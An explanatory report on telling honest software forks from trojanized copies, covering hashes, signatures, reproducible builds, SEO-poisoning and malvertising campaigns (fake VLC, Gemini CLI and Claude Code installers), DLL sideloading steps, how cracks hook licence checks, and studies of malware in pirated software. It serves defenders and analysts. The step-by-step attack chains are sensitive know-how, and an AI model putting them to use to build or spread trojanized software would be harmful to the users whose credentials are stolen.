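# Telling legitimate software forks from trojanized copies, and what carries over to modified AI models

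## What has to be told apart, and in what order to check it

A software fork is a modified version of a program that someone other than the original authors publishes openly, under their own identity. A trojanized copy is a version that works as its users expect but also carries a hidden harmful function, such as a routine that steals passwords. To make either one, someone copies another person's program, changes it and puts the result online. So a difference from the original proves very little about whether a copy is a legitimate fork or a trojanized one.

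Open-source licences let anyone distribute copies of a program and modified versions of it. The GNU Project's *What is Free Software?* includes both among the four freedoms that users of a free program must have. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006) allows a licence to be called open source only if it grants the same permissions.

In return, licences mostly require honesty about authorship. The Open Source Initiative allows a licence to require a new name or version number for modified versions, because users "have a right to know who is responsible" for their software. The Free Software Foundation's GNU General Public License requires people who publish modified versions to mark them as changed, so that nobody blames earlier authors for new faults. The Apache Software Foundation's *Apache 2.0 License* requires prominent notices in every changed file.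 Honest forkers generally comply, but criminals can easily ignore the rule or write a false notice, so an examiner has to check whether any notice is true.

People fork software for many ordinary reasons. Zhou, Vasilescu and Kästner (2020), in *How Has Forking Changed in the Last 20 Years?*, identified 15,306 "hard forks" on GitHub, the dominant site for publishing source code. A hard fork, in their usage, starts a separate line of development, typically under a new name. People start one because the original does not meet their needs, because they have fallen out with its maintainers, or because the maintainers have stopped work. The Apache web server, for example, began as a fork of an abandoned program. Developers probably make most copies on GitHub to prepare a small change and offer it back to the original project.

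Malicious copies are rare among forks. In *What the Fork?*, Cao and Dolan-Gavitt (2022) scanned 68,879 forks of 35 popular cryptocurrency projects and found 26 that hosted malware, or about one in 2,650. They chose cryptocurrency because the money in it attracts attackers.

### One editor, four copies

Heronpad is a fictional text editor. Its developers keep the source code in a public repository (a project's files and the history of changes to them) and offer a finished installer on their website. They are the *upstream*, the original project or publisher that others copy from. Four other versions are in circulation.

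- **Stiltpad.** A developer adds a spelling checker, renames the program, lists the changes and publishes it under her own name. This is a fork.
- **The mirror.** A university server offers the upstream installer, identical to the last byte, to spare the Heronpad site some traffic.
- **The clean namesake.** A stranger changes the default font, wraps the editor in a new installer and offers it on his own site as "Heronpad", with the heron logo. It does no harm. This is a *repackage*: a copy of someone else's program in a new installer or archive, with or without changes.
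- **The stealer.** Another stranger does the same, but this "Heronpad" also sends the user's saved passwords to a server abroad. It opens and saves text files perfectly well. This is a trojanized copy.

The terms overlap because "repackage" describes how someone put the copy together, while "trojanized" describes what is hidden in it. The stealer is therefore a repackage as well. A fork can also be trojanized, as Stiltpad would be if its developer hid a stealer in the spelling checker.

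All this happens to real programs. Cao and Dolan-Gavitt describe how thieves forked Electrum, a Bitcoin wallet, under official-looking accounts and tricked users into downloading versions that sent off their wallet seeds, the secrets that control the money. *I discovered a large-scale malware distribution campaign on GitHub* (2026) describes how a developer searched for their own project and found a stranger's repository with the same name, description and complete history of changes. It also listed the developer as a contributor. The only addition was a link to an archive containing a Trojan. A script then found about 10,000 repositories that fitted the pattern.

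GitHub did not label those copies as forks. It applies that label to every copy made with its fork button, changed or not, and to no others. Pietri, Rousseau and Zacchiroli (2020), in *Forking Without Clicking*, found that 44.7% of 41.4 million non-empty GitHub repositories belonged to a family of forks by GitHub's own records, but 61.1% shared a complete source tree with at least one other repository. Anyone relying on the label would therefore have missed up to 6.8 million related repositories.

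### Hashes, signatures and builds

A *hash* is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. The common function SHA-256 reads the whole file and returns a number written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing one letter in a menu produces a completely different one. Nobody has published a practical way to construct a second file that matches a given SHA-256 hash.

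If upstream publishes its installer's hash on its website, anyone who downloads from the mirror can hash their copy and confirm within a second or so that the files are identical. The other three copies fail this check, but the mismatch doesn't show what was changed, because a new font alters the hash as completely as a password stealer does. The reference hash also has to come from upstream by a route the attacker doesn't control. Otherwise, the stranger behind the stealer can post the stealer's own hash beside the download button, and it will match.

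Most version-control systems, the tools that record changes to source code, also identify each commit (one recorded set of changes) by a cryptographic hash. Two repositories that contain the same commit hash therefore share some history, wherever they are hosted. But as Pietri and colleagues point out, this relation is symmetric, so the match alone does not establish which repository came first.

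A *signature* ties a file to the holder of a key. The publisher generates two related numbers, keeps one private and gives the other to everybody. A toy version of RSA, a widely used scheme, fits on the back of an envelope:

1. The public key is the pair 3 and 33. The private key is 7. The installer's hash is 4.
2. To sign, the publisher raises 4 to the 7th power, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, which is 16. That is the signature.
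3. To check it, a user raises 16 to the 3rd power, which gives 4,096, and divides by 33. The remainder is 4, the same as the hash, so the signature is good.
4. If somebody alters the installer and its hash becomes 5, the check still returns 4, and the mismatch exposes the change.

Real keys are hundreds of digits long, so nobody can feasibly work out the private number from the public ones. A successful check proves that whoever holds the private key signed exactly these bytes. It doesn't prove who that person is; certificates are meant to do that by tying keys to vetted names. It also doesn't prove that the file is harmless, because the stealer's author can generate a pair of keys and sign the stealer, and the signature will pass the check.

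The *build* is the process that turns source code, which people can read, into a program. A compiler translates the source code into machine instructions, a linker joins those to ready-made libraries, and a packaging tool combines the result with icons and settings into an installer. The finished program is called a *binary*. Compiling removes comments, most names and much of the structure, so finding a stealer inside a binary takes skill.

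A binary also doesn't prove which source it came from. A newer compiler, or even the date a build tool writes into the file, can change the bytes. Someone who compiles Stiltpad from its published source may well get a different hash from the published installer's, even if the developer is honest. Rebuilding is a usable check only when a project has prepared for it. Attackers can exploit this by showing clean source and offering a different binary next to it. Of the 26 malicious forks that Cao and Dolan-Gavitt found, 12 kept the malware in the "releases" area, where GitHub lets a repository's owner upload finished files. The two researchers recommended that GitHub accept releases only from automated builds that the public can verify.

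### Four questions

People who ask whether a copy is "legitimate" tend to combine four questions: who published it, what they changed, whether they disclosed the change, and whether an outsider can confirm the answers or must take the publisher's word for them.

| Copy | Who published it? | What changed? | Disclosed? | Can an outsider confirm this? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stiltpad | A named developer | Name, spelling checker | Yes | Largely, if her signature checks out and her binary matches her source |
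| The mirror | Upstream; a university hosts it | Nothing | Nothing to disclose | Yes, by comparing hashes |
| The clean namesake | A stranger posing as upstream | Installer, default font | No | The changes, with effort; the stranger's identity, probably not |
| The stealer | A stranger posing as upstream | Installer, password stealer | No | The changes, with more effort; the stranger's identity, probably not |

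The only important difference between the clean namesake and the stealer is in the column about what changed. An examiner who checks only identity and disclosure will therefore treat them alike. That policy is defensible because both mislead users about who is behind the program, but it doesn't establish that either contains malware. Checking only for malware would clear the clean namesake, even though the stranger who runs its site could later replace the program with a stealer.

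A release can pass one check and fail another in other ways too. If Stiltpad's developer signs every release but quietly adds a function that logs what people type, users can confirm who published it but haven't been told about the logging. If she publishes a careful list of changes but builds the installer from different source code, she has disclosed something, but nobody outside can confirm that it is true.

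Stars and contributor lists are weak evidence on the first question, who is behind a copy, because both can be faked. *Weaponizing the Commons* (Cheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) catalogues eight ways of abusing GitHub, several of which target the signs that visitors use to judge a project. Sellers offer fake "stars", which users give to show approval. A repository's owner can credit a famous programmer as co-author by putting that person's email address in a commit message, and GitHub does not notify the person.

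A copy can pass on all four questions and still be dangerous to use. *Did You Forkget It?* (2025) started from 7,162 repositories that appear in a database of known security flaws and found 2.2 million forks with at least one presumed vulnerable commit that the upstream repository lacks. Few of those forks are likely to be malicious. An honest fork may be badly maintained, which is a real problem but a separate one from malice.

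### From cheap checks to costly ones

The checks differ enormously in price, and it makes sense to begin with those that take minutes:

1. Find out where the file came from: which site, which account, which link led there.
2. Look at the name, and at whether it belongs to someone else.
3. Compute the hash and check the signature. The computer needs seconds; finding a trustworthy reference hash or public key can take longer.
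4. Compare the copy with the original to find out what changed. For a binary this can mean days of expert work.
5. Rebuild the file from its published source, if the source exists and the build is repeatable.
6. Set the changes against what the publisher told users. The reading is quick, but it has to wait until somebody knows what the changes are.

A hash that matches upstream's ends the inquiry into whether anyone modified the copy, though upstream itself may still have a problem. Nothing else near the top of the list is as decisive. Only two of Cao and Dolan-Gavitt's 26 malicious forks used a misleading name, so a name check alone would have missed the other 24. (Some of those probably served as storage for attackers who had already broken into a machine, and had no need to fool anybody.)

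Their scanner also avoids unnecessary work. It collects a fork's changed files and releases, then discards everything that isn't an executable program. Next, it looks for similar samples it has already seen, and finally searches for known malware and suspicious capabilities.

If an early filter discards a trojanized copy, later checks can't catch it. The developer who found the 2026 campaign could make only 5,000 requests an hour to GitHub, so the script first narrowed 16 million recent updates to repositories that changed every few hours. It found 14 matches. The trojanized copies turned out to change less often than that, and a looser filter produced 40,000 candidates, of which about 10,000 fitted the pattern. A shallow scan can also miss a trojanized copy. VirusTotal, a service that runs files and links past many antivirus products, found nothing wrong when the developer submitted the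 link to an archive, but detected a Trojan in the archive itself.

### Two ways to be wrong

An examiner can block an honest fork or pass a trojanized copy, and a rule that reduces one error usually increases the other. Antivirus products often flag cryptocurrency miners, including those that people install on purpose, so Cao and Dolan-Gavitt reported a miner only if it showed further signs of malice. This protected honest forks, but they acknowledge that some of the forks they left unreported may have been malicious. Their scanner also did not examine changes to source code, so the figure of 26 is best read as a minimum.

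Malicious forks are so rare that even an accurate rule can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a rule catches all 26 malicious forks and wrongly flags just 1% of the other 68,853. It raises 26 correct alarms and about 689 false ones, so 96% of its alarms are wrong. For half its alarms to be correct, it could wrongly flag only about one legitimate fork in 2,650. How much suspicion a copy deserves depends heavily on where it was found. Among the 40,000 frequently updated repositories of the 2026 campaign, a quarter fitted the pattern, so the same 1% rule would raise about 300 false alarms against 10,000 correct ones.

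This is also a reason to be cautious about published accuracy figures. Cheng and colleagues report that their detector scored above 89% in every category of abuse, but they tested it on 392 cases balanced between abusive and innocent ones. Where abuse is rare, a much larger share of its alarms would be false.

The two errors also differ in how easily they can be undone. A developer whose fork is wrongly blocklisted can complain and someone can reverse the decision, although users may meanwhile lose the only version that anybody still maintains. A user whose passwords are stolen by a trojanized copy cannot undo the theft. A company that controls its own computers can reasonably block every copy it cannot verify, but a site that hosts hundreds of millions of repositories would shut out many honest developers if it did the same. GitHub seems to lean toward leaving copies up. It deleted the ones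 on the 2026 developer's first list, but new ones that the script found afterwards were still online two weeks later.

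## Checking where the file came from: search ads and lookalike download pages

Most people get a program by searching for its name and clicking one of the first results. Criminals exploit this habit through *SEO (search engine optimisation) poisoning*, which pushes a fake download page up the ordinary results, and *malvertising*, which places an advertisement above them. Both lead the user to a page that looks like the publisher's, where they download a trojanized copy. An examiner who knows which site the program should come from could expose most of these copies by checking where the file was downloaded.

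### From a search to an infection

In March 2026 the security company NCC Group and its Dutch arm Fox-IT noticed a run of alerts on their clients' networks, all involving ScreenConnect, a legitimate program that lets IT staff control a computer remotely. In *ASYNCing Feeling*, Glue, Ashmore and colleagues traced the alerts to an unknown operator who had been active since October 2025 and had imitated 29 programs and games, including the video player VLC, the recording program OBS Studio and the office suite LibreOffice.

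The operator started by registering lookalike domains, such as "vlc-media" under .com and "studio-obs" under .net. Registrars sell such names within minutes and rarely ask whether the buyer is connected to the product. VLC's real site is named after VideoLAN, the organisation behind it, so a user who doesn't know this may find the fake address more convincing.

Next, the operator worked on the search rankings. The fake pages carried language tags, which help search engines match a page to a visitor's language. They also included made-up user ratings in a format that search engines can display beside a result. The fake OBS page contained Chinese keywords to attract people searching in Mandarin.

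Other attackers use ads instead. Bîzgă (2026), in *Hijacked Google Ads Push Fake 7-Zip, Notepad++ and Office Downloads*, reports that the security company Bitdefender found at least 35 hijacked Google advertiser accounts running more than 200 malicious ads. Many of the accounts had previously advertised hotels, law firms or charities, and an established account probably attracts less scrutiny than a new one. The ads led Mac users to shared Evernote notes with instructions to paste a command into Terminal, the Mac app for running typed commands. Laurente-Ticong (2026), in *Fake Claude Code Installers Spread Through Google Ads*, describes a similar scheme in October, in which the ads led to the fake page through Bing redirects.

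On the fake VLC page, the download button delivered an archive named vlc-3.0.23-win64-setup.zip. It held genuine VLC files, but the operator had replaced one of them, libvlc.dll. Windows programs keep much of their code in separate files called libraries, or DLLs, and load them when they start. Windows typically looks for a library in the program's own folder and doesn't ask who wrote it. An attacker can therefore leave the program untouched and put a malicious library with the expected name beside it, a technique known as *DLL sideloading*. In this case it worked as follows:

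1. The victim opens VLC, which loads the altered libvlc.dll.
2. If the library lacks administrator rights, it triggers the usual Windows prompt to request them.
3. It opens another file from the archive, libvisual_plugin.dll. Despite its name, this is an encrypted archive with the password 0000, and it contains an installer.
4. The library runs that installer without showing a window. The installer sets up ScreenConnect as a "Microsoft Update Service" and connects it to the operator's server.
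5. The library then starts the real VLC package, which the operator had disguised as libgoom_setup.dll, and exits.

The operator later used ScreenConnect to install AsyncRAT, a remote-control trojan. This version recorded keystrokes and replaced cryptocurrency addresses on the clipboard with the operator's own.

The campaign was larger than the first investigation suggested. Kaspersky (2026), a Russian security company, counted more than 90 fake domains in ten languages, with registrations peaking in February 2026. The Hacker News (2026) lists a control server and a scheduled task from Kaspersky's findings that also appear in the NCC Group report, so the two companies were almost certainly investigating the same operator. Antipov (2026) reports in *Скачали программу с первой строчки поиска?* that the attacks had paused by the end of March, but many of the fake pages were still online in July.

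### Why a working program proves little

Victims of the VLC package saw the player open normally. The operator had good reason to arrange this, because users may suspect a download if the program fails to start.

In August 2025 FortiGuard Labs, the research arm of the security company Fortinet, found the same combination in fake installers for DeepL, a translation program. Infosecurity Magazine's *SEO Poisoning Targets Chinese Users with Fake Software Sites* describes lookalike domains with small character substitutions and a script that sent visitors through several redirects to the download. The installer contained the real application and a malicious library, EnumW.dll. The library first checked that the Windows Installer had launched it and ran timing and hardware tests to detect an analyst's test machine. It then assembled its remaining parts from fragments stored across the package.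 An automated scan could therefore run the installer and record only a normal DeepL installation.

Fake installation pages for two command-line coding tools, Google's Gemini CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code, used no installer file. EclecticIQ's *SEO poisoning campaign leverages Gemini and Claude Code impersonation to deliver infostealer* (2026) describes the Gemini version. The page asked visitors to paste one command into PowerShell, a Windows tool for running typed commands and scripts. The command fetched a script that loaded a password stealer directly into memory in a hidden window, while the visible window installed the genuine Gemini tool from npm, a public registry of software packages. By the time the real installation finished, the stealer had already sent off browser logins, session cookies from Slack and Teams, and VPN credentials.

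A successful start is weak evidence that a copy is legitimate. Suppose, using invented figures, that 1% of the copies an examiner sees are trojanized, and that 98% of legitimate copies and 95% of trojanized ones start properly. Among 10,000 copies, 9,702 legitimate and 95 trojanized ones would start properly. The chance that a working copy is trojanized is therefore 95 out of 9,797, or 0.97%, compared with 1% before anyone opened the program.

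These cases are also hard to investigate afterwards. The Gemini tool left on the victim's machine is Google's own, and the VLC that opened came from a legitimate package. An examiner who compares only the installed program with the upstream version may find no difference. The evidence is in the downloaded archive, the command history, or a remote-control service that nobody remembers installing.

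### What rank, design and file names are worth

A search engine ranks pages by how well they seem to answer a query and doesn't verify who runs them. EclecticIQ found the fake Gemini page ranked above the real one. Even in unpaid results, a high position is weak evidence that a page is genuine, and an ad's position shows mainly that someone's account was charged for it.

A convincing page doesn't show that a download is genuine, because anyone can copy a web page. Some sites also fool people who inspect the links. Bukhteyev (2026), in *Impersonation, Click Hijacking, and TDS*, examined more than 100 polished sites posing as the homes of open-source and free programs, including Ghidra, a tool that malware analysts use. A visitor who hovered over the download button could see a genuine GitHub address, but a script on the page intercepted the first click and sent the browser through a chain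 of redirects, which sorted visitors by country, browser and VPN use. Some visitors received malware, and others received harmless software such as the Opera browser. A second click often led to the real GitHub page.

An examiner who returns to such a site to repeat the download may therefore get a clean file and wrongly clear the first one. The result can also depend on when the site is checked. Another company, Fullstory, checked sites from this cluster in November 2025 and found no direct abuse in its samples, but Bukhteyev recorded malware coming through those sites from early January 2026.

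Other sites show different pages to different visitors. WatchGuard's *Ongoing Widespread Credential Harvesting Campaign Targets VPN Providers* describes a fake site for the company's own VPN program. People who typed in its address saw a harmless information page, while those who arrived from a search engine saw a convincing download page. To check a reported site properly, an examiner has to reach it the same way the victim did, preferably on a machine that holds nothing of value.

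File names are the easiest of all to fake. Microsoft (2026) tracked a campaign that imitated Razer, Kaspersky and other brands, mainly to reach Chinese-speaking users. The campaign's server appears to have built a new archive for each request. One computer downloaded two archives with the same name about 69 seconds apart, and their contents differed. Each new archive has a new hash, so a list of known malicious hashes is of little use against the next download.

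### Reaching the publisher by another route

The most useful habit is to get the publisher's web address from somewhere the attacker doesn't control, such as an old bookmark, the help menu of a copy already in use, or a company's list of approved software. Guessing the address by adding ".com" to the product's name is risky because attackers prepare for that guess.

A file already on the machine may carry a record of its origin. Windows browsers usually attach a note to a download that gives the file's address and often the address of the page that linked to it. Microsoft used this kind of data to connect the archives in its case to the fake pages that served them. The note can disappear when somebody copies the file to a USB stick, and a command that loads a script directly into memory may never create one.

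A file's address alone can mislead, because honest projects often use mirrors and outside hosts, and attackers do too. Microsoft found a fake Fortinet site whose download button fetched a malicious archive from GitHub. A GitHub address shows where the file is stored, but the examiner still has to find out who owns the repository and whether the upstream project links to it.

A publisher's official site can also serve a compromised file. CyberInsider reports that QuickFox, a VPN provider, removed malicious components from its own Windows installer after Fortinet notified the company. Customers who had typed in the official address still got the compromised version. Checking where the file came from can't catch this, because it did come from the publisher.

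### Comparing hashes

The fake VLC archive wouldn't match the hash published by upstream, and neither would any of the changing archives in Microsoft's case. Attackers can evade a list of known bad hashes by constantly changing the archive, but the changed versions still won't match the published hash.

As with the Heronpad stealer, a hash copied from the fake page will match the file downloaded there, so a match doesn't show that the file is legitimate. Checking another page from the search results may not help either. Glue and colleagues list three fake VLC domains ("vlc-media" under .com and .net, and "vlc-player" under .net), so two download pages that agree may belong to the same operator.

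The user also has to hash the download exactly as it arrived, before unpacking it. The fake VLC archive contained a legitimate VLC package alongside the altered library, so hashing only the package could produce a match with upstream. With pasted commands, like those on the fake Gemini page, the user has no installer to hash.

### Using a package manager

A *package manager* is a program that installs other software by name from a fixed catalogue, so the user doesn't have to choose a download page. Many package managers also automatically compare each file with a stored hash. Someone who typed Google's own npm command for the Gemini tool would have received the same genuine program as the victims, but without the stealer.

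A package manager installs whichever package the user names, so the user still has to get the name right. On npm, a prefix can identify the organisation behind a package, as "@google" does for Google's tool. ITPro's *Developers warned to avoid 'early-access' Google Gemini tools* reports that researchers at NordVPN found lookalike package names, already registered or in preparation, that relied on developers leaving the prefix out.

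Attackers can also imitate the package manager. EclecticIQ found a fake page for Node.js, a common programming tool, that told visitors to install it through Chocolatey, a real package manager for Windows. The command on the page contacted a fake Chocolatey site ending in .net and ran the password stealer. The instructions would have looked normal to an experienced developer because the real Chocolatey does offer Node.js. A package manager therefore protects people best if it is already installed or comes with the operating system.

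Administrators can take the decision away from users by offering an internal catalogue and blocking everything else. Blocklists of malicious addresses are a weaker substitute. In the VLC campaign, a script added random characters to each download link, so blocking one link didn't stop the next employee from downloading the file, and administrators had to block the whole domain. Blocklists also lag behind new malicious sites. Infosecurity Magazine's *Fake Gemini and Claude Code Sites Spread Infostealers Through SEO Poisoning* dates the first malicious domains to early March 2026 and the first public warning to 21 April.

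A list of approved programs can also have gaps. Kaspersky points out that companies often approve remote-access tools, which makes ScreenConnect a convenient choice for an intruder. In the packages Kaspersky analysed, the user opened a genuine, signed Microsoft program with a malicious library beside it. A rule that trusts Microsoft's signature would let the program start, and the malicious library would load with it unless the administrator had also written rules for libraries.

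## Checking an openly unauthorised copy: malware and trust signals in cracked software

A *crack* is a change that bypasses a program's licence check. People who look for cracked software know that someone other than the publisher has altered it, whereas a fake VLC page works only if visitors mistake it for the real one. The market research company IDC (2006) called software "pirated" if it was unlicensed and "counterfeit" if somebody deliberately presented it as genuine. Openly cracked programs are pirated in this sense. Their makers disclose the crack, but the programs may contain other changes.

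### What a crack admits

reverse.put.as' *Cracking the Crackers* (2025) describes how a reverse engineer, someone who works out what a program does without its source code, took apart a crack of Downie, a video downloader for Macs. It came from TNT, a cracking group that may be based in Russia. The crack works like this:

1. TNT adds its own library to the app and edits one of the app's components so that it loads the library at startup.
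2. The library unscrambles a list of function names, which TNT had scrambled to hide them from a text search.
3. It finds those functions in memory and overwrites the first bytes of each with a jump to a replacement.
4. When Downie runs its licence check, the replacement reports a valid licence.

The same technique can change anything else in the app. Downie contains messages supporting Ukraine and enables them if the computer's language is Russian. TNT's library also disabled the language check and the functions behind the messages. Using Downie for free doesn't require that change, and a user who knew only about the licence check would have no reason to expect it.

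The engineer found no malware in the few TNT samples examined. The Downie library scrambles its code and closes the app if it detects a debugger (a tool for watching a program run). Malware often does both, but cracking groups also have a reason to, because they race each other to release and a rival could reuse an unprotected crack on the app's next version. The scrambling is therefore weak evidence of malware, though it makes the crack harder for outsiders to check.

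Hash checks and antivirus scans are also less useful here, because a cracked program never matches the original publisher's hash and the licence bypass alone may trigger an antivirus warning.

### Infected computers

The best-known figure on malware in pirated software, 61%, comes from a 2014 study by IDC and the National University of Singapore (NUS) of 203 new PCs loaded with pirated software. SecurityWeek reports that Microsoft sponsored the study, and Microsoft's *Malware on pirated software costs global enterprises more than US$500 billion* (2014) presents it as part of a campaign about the dangers of piracy. Microsoft's interest in a high figure is a reason to look closely at the study's design.

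The PCs came from resellers and shops in 11 countries. According to Microsoft's *New research forecasts the staggering cost of cybercrime* (2014), the sellers offered them as "new", so some buyers may not have known that the software was pirated. The figure may therefore reflect dishonest computer shops more than people who download cracks on purpose.

*Malware in Pirated Software*, by Kumar, Madhavan and colleagues, reports a rate of 63%, but probably from largely the same machines, so it is poor confirmation of the first study. The NUS researchers hired buyers in the same 11 countries in late 2013 and early 2014. The buyers posed as ordinary customers, avoided well-known chains and didn't ask for pirated software. The researchers then scanned copies of 194 hard disks with five antivirus products. They found malware on 31% of the PCs from the United States and on all 11 from Mexico, but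 no country supplied more than 20 PCs. The country rates work out to about 61% overall, rather than the reported 63%. The paper lists no sponsor.

Kumar and colleagues didn't scan licensed PCs from the same shops, so their study can't show how much of the malware came from piracy and how much from careless or dishonest sellers. IDC's *Causes and Costs of Security Threats from Pirated Software in Europe 2017*, which Microsoft also sponsored, says its research proves causation. It reports a correlation of 0.77, across 102 countries, between the share of software that is unlicensed and the rate at which computers encounter malware. But countries with a lot of piracy may also have older computers and fewer security updates, which could produce a correlation even if most of the malware arrived by other routes.

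### Discs, downloads and detections

*Unveiling the Connection Between Malware and Pirated Software in Southeast Asian Countries*, a later NUS study by Iqbal, Aman and colleagues, examined about 750 pirated programs from 90 PCs, 165 discs and 300 downloads. Scans with seven antivirus products found average rates of 34% for adware, which forces advertisements on users, and 35% for trojans.

These percentages are detections per 100 programs, not the share of programs infected. The researchers calculated a rate for each source, then averaged the results across the antivirus products and the three sources. The adware rates were 52% for discs, 40% for PCs and 9% for downloads, which average to the reported 34%. Because one program can contain several pieces of malware, a rate can exceed 100%. For all types of malware together, it was 117% on discs, 96% on PCs and 26% in downloads. At one point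 the paper presents the 96% as the chance of getting malware with a new computer, but it means 96 detections per 100 programs.

Microsoft's *NUS study* (2017) announces research that Microsoft commissioned. It apparently describes the same PCs and discs as Iqbal and colleagues, who name no sponsor. The numbers, countries and antivirus products all match. The announcement counts infected items instead, and reports malware on 92% of the PCs and 61% of the discs. The 61% and 117% figures for discs therefore seem to come from the same sample.

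The two publications used different downloads. Microsoft reports malware in 34% of 203 downloads, while Iqbal and colleagues collected 300 in 2022 and favoured popular ones. They suggest their low rate for downloads shows that piracy sites are working to keep malware out. The low rate could equally reflect the choice of popular files or the passage of time, since their buyers had bought the discs and PCs more than six years before the downloads were collected.

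An invented example shows how much the counting method matters. A shop sells four PCs with three pirated programs on each. A scanner finds two trojans in one program on the first PC. On each of the second and third PCs, it finds one program that comes with an *activation tool*, which makes unlicensed software run as if it were licensed. It finds nothing on the fourth.

| What is counted | With activation tools | Without them |
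|---|---|---|
| Infected PCs | 3 of 4 (75%) | 1 of 4 (25%) |
| Infected programs | 3 of 12 (25%) | 1 of 12 (8%) |
| Detections per program | 4 to 12 (33%) | 2 to 12 (17%) |

### When the antivirus flags the crack itself

Antivirus products often classify activation tools and *key generators*, programs that produce fake licence keys, as "hacktools". Iqbal and colleagues cite AutoKMS, which activates Windows and Office illegally. They consider it benign in itself but say that some products flag it as malware and that a copy from an untrustworthy source may contain something worse.

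The 63% figure could depend heavily on whether hacktools count as malware. Kumar and colleagues found 55 strains of hacktool, nearly as many as the 60 strains of trojan, and took the hacktools as a sign of organised criminals stealing passwords and card numbers. Some were probably ordinary activation tools, which are to be expected on a PC with pirated Windows. The paper doesn't report how many PCs had only hacktools, so readers can't tell from it how much excluding them would lower the rate. The researchers also point out that no antivirus product detects everything, which would make the true rate higher than the measured one.

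Infosecurity Magazine reports that Microsoft detected more than five million key generators in the first half of 2012, which put them at the top of its worldwide threat list. Some came with other malware and some were trojans under a false name, but the total doesn't show how many there were of each.

More recent figures have similar problems. *DarkGram* (Saha Roy, Khanmohammadi and colleagues, 2024) studied 339 Telegram channels that shared pirated software, stolen passwords and other illicit material. It classed 1,210 of 3,205 program files (38%) as malicious, counting a file only if an online analysis service and at least two antivirus products flagged it. This protects against one oversensitive product, but several products may flag the same activation tool. Nearly all the files came from channels for pirated software or hacking tools, and subscribers to the hacking channels may have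 wanted malware to use on other people.

A 2017 study by the European Union Intellectual Property Office distinguished malware from merely unwanted programs. According to TorrentFreak's *EU Publishes Research into Malware & PUPs on Pirate Sites*, researchers searched for popular films, television programmes, music and games, visited more than 1,000 sites in each of two rounds and clicked every suspicious link. They collected about 4,000 files. Although the agency works against piracy, the researchers concluded that such sites are not normally a dominant source of malware. Most of the titles were entertainment, so this finding doesn't contradict high malware rates among cracked programs.

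The specific malware name in each detection is more useful to an examiner than any of these percentages. If several antivirus products report only a hacktool, they may be confirming what the crack's maker already admitted, but a report of a password stealer is new information. Users who have learned to dismiss every warning about a crack will miss the difference.

### How pirates decide whom to trust

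People who download cracks can't rely on the publisher, so they look for a known release group, an uploader with a good history, a high download count or approving comments.

A group's name is easy to copy. TNT signs its releases and publishes their hashes, but reverse.put.as doubts that many users check them.

Kryczka, Cuevas and colleagues (2011), in *TorrentGuard*, measured how people forged these signals on The Pirate Bay, then the leading index for BitTorrent, a system in which users download files from one another. Over two weeks, the researchers collected 29,330 listings and classed 35% as fake because the site had deleted the accounts behind them. Most of the fakes led to scams rather than malware, and many posed as films, but the methods would work equally well for cracked programs:

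- **Names.** Some fakers added the tag of a trusted uploader, such as "[eztv]", to their titles.
- **Popularity.** BitTorrent listings show how many people are sharing a complete copy. Fakers connected to the counting server many times from one machine, and the server counted each connection as another person.
- **Account history.** The median faker used six accounts in the two weeks. A few took over accounts that already had a good record.

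User reports worked, but often too late. Accounts that posted many fakes at once lasted 92 minutes on average before the site deleted them, and each of those fakes attracted about 84 downloaders. Accounts that posted only one or two fakes lasted 253 minutes.

Kryczka and colleagues did better by tracking internet addresses instead of account names. Of the fakes they could trace, 90% came from 20 addresses. Their tool flagged everything new from an address once the site had deleted three accounts linked to it, which caught about half of all fakes at the moment of publication. Fakers could open a new account in a few minutes but had to pay to rent a new server. The method would work less well against fakers who changed addresses often, but few did at the time.

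Telegram gives users even less chance to warn each other. Only a channel's administrators can start posts, and Saha Roy and colleagues found that 81.3% of posts either didn't allow replies or had none. They also found that nine of the ten most common emoji reactions to posts containing malware or phishing links were approving, which is fairly direct evidence that approval is not a reliable sign of safety. The users may have been sincere, since the programs may well have worked.

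A channel's reputation can also survive its removal. Telegram took down 64 of the channels during the study, but 52 of them had already posted links to replacements. A median of 43.8% of followers moved to the replacements within a week.

Critical comments are probably more trustworthy than praise. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) shows a malicious repository with 111 stars, at least 109 of them suspected fakes. Someone, presumably a victim, had posted a warning there about hidden malware. An attacker can buy praise in bulk but has no reason to post such a warning, although a rival might.

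Piracy communities also keep lists of sites that members consider safe. A good list can help people avoid fake crack pages like those described in Sophos' *Fake pirated software sites serve up malware droppers as a service*, which sent visitors through affiliate links to malware or unwanted programs. But a listed site can change hands, or an uploader there can post a malicious file, before anyone updates the list. Neither Kryczka and colleagues nor Saha Roy and colleagues tested whether people who follow such lists get less malware.

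### Cracks on Macs and in companies

Even an honest release group has little control over where its work goes. *Why Join the Navy if You Can Be a Pirate?* (Středa and Žalud, 2026) describes how cracked Mac programs pass through mirror sites, torrents, forums and Telegram channels. Anyone who re-uploads a program can add a cryptocurrency miner or a password stealer. A clean sample from the start of the chain, like the ones that reverse.put.as examined, is therefore weak evidence that the copy a user finds is clean.

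Středa and Žalud work for Gen Digital, which owns the antivirus brands Avast and Norton. In the first 48 hours of tracking one wave of cracked apps, Gen's products blocked about 108,000 attempts to open them. One user could account for many of those attempts. Gen also doesn't report how many cracked apps its products allowed to run, so readers can't calculate an infection rate. The two analysts say Gen blocks a cracked app because it has found something malicious, not just because the app is pirated. If so, the figures avoid the hacktool problem, but the analysts give no breakdown that would let an outsider check.

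The installation guides are themselves dangerous. They commonly tell users to switch off Gatekeeper, which blocks apps from unidentified developers, and System Integrity Protection, which protects critical system files. Users then run the crack with administrator rights and give it access to the whole disk. A harmless crack may come with the same instructions as a trojanized one, so users who follow them may be running malware without these protections. About 42% of the blocked attempts came from Macs that Apple no longer supports, which may already lack recent security fixes.

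In organisations, the software usually cracked is Windows and Office. Microsoft lets companies activate both over their own networks through a key management service. Activation tools alter a computer so that this service accepts pirated keys. Talos, Cisco's security research group, calls these tools "Cracktivators". It found most of the organisations using them in Europe, especially Eastern Europe, and came across many while looking for intruders in Ukraine's critical infrastructure. In North America, the tools were most common in manufacturing and education.

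Talos often found remote-access trojans and cryptocurrency miners on systems with activation tools, and it has seen attackers bundle this malware with the tools. Unlicensed systems may also miss security updates, so some infections may have arrived separately. Talos gives no figure for how often an activation tool comes with malware. A company can act without that figure, because an activation tool on a work computer already shows that someone installed unapproved software, probably with administrator rights.

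## Checking the name: trademark rules for open-source forks

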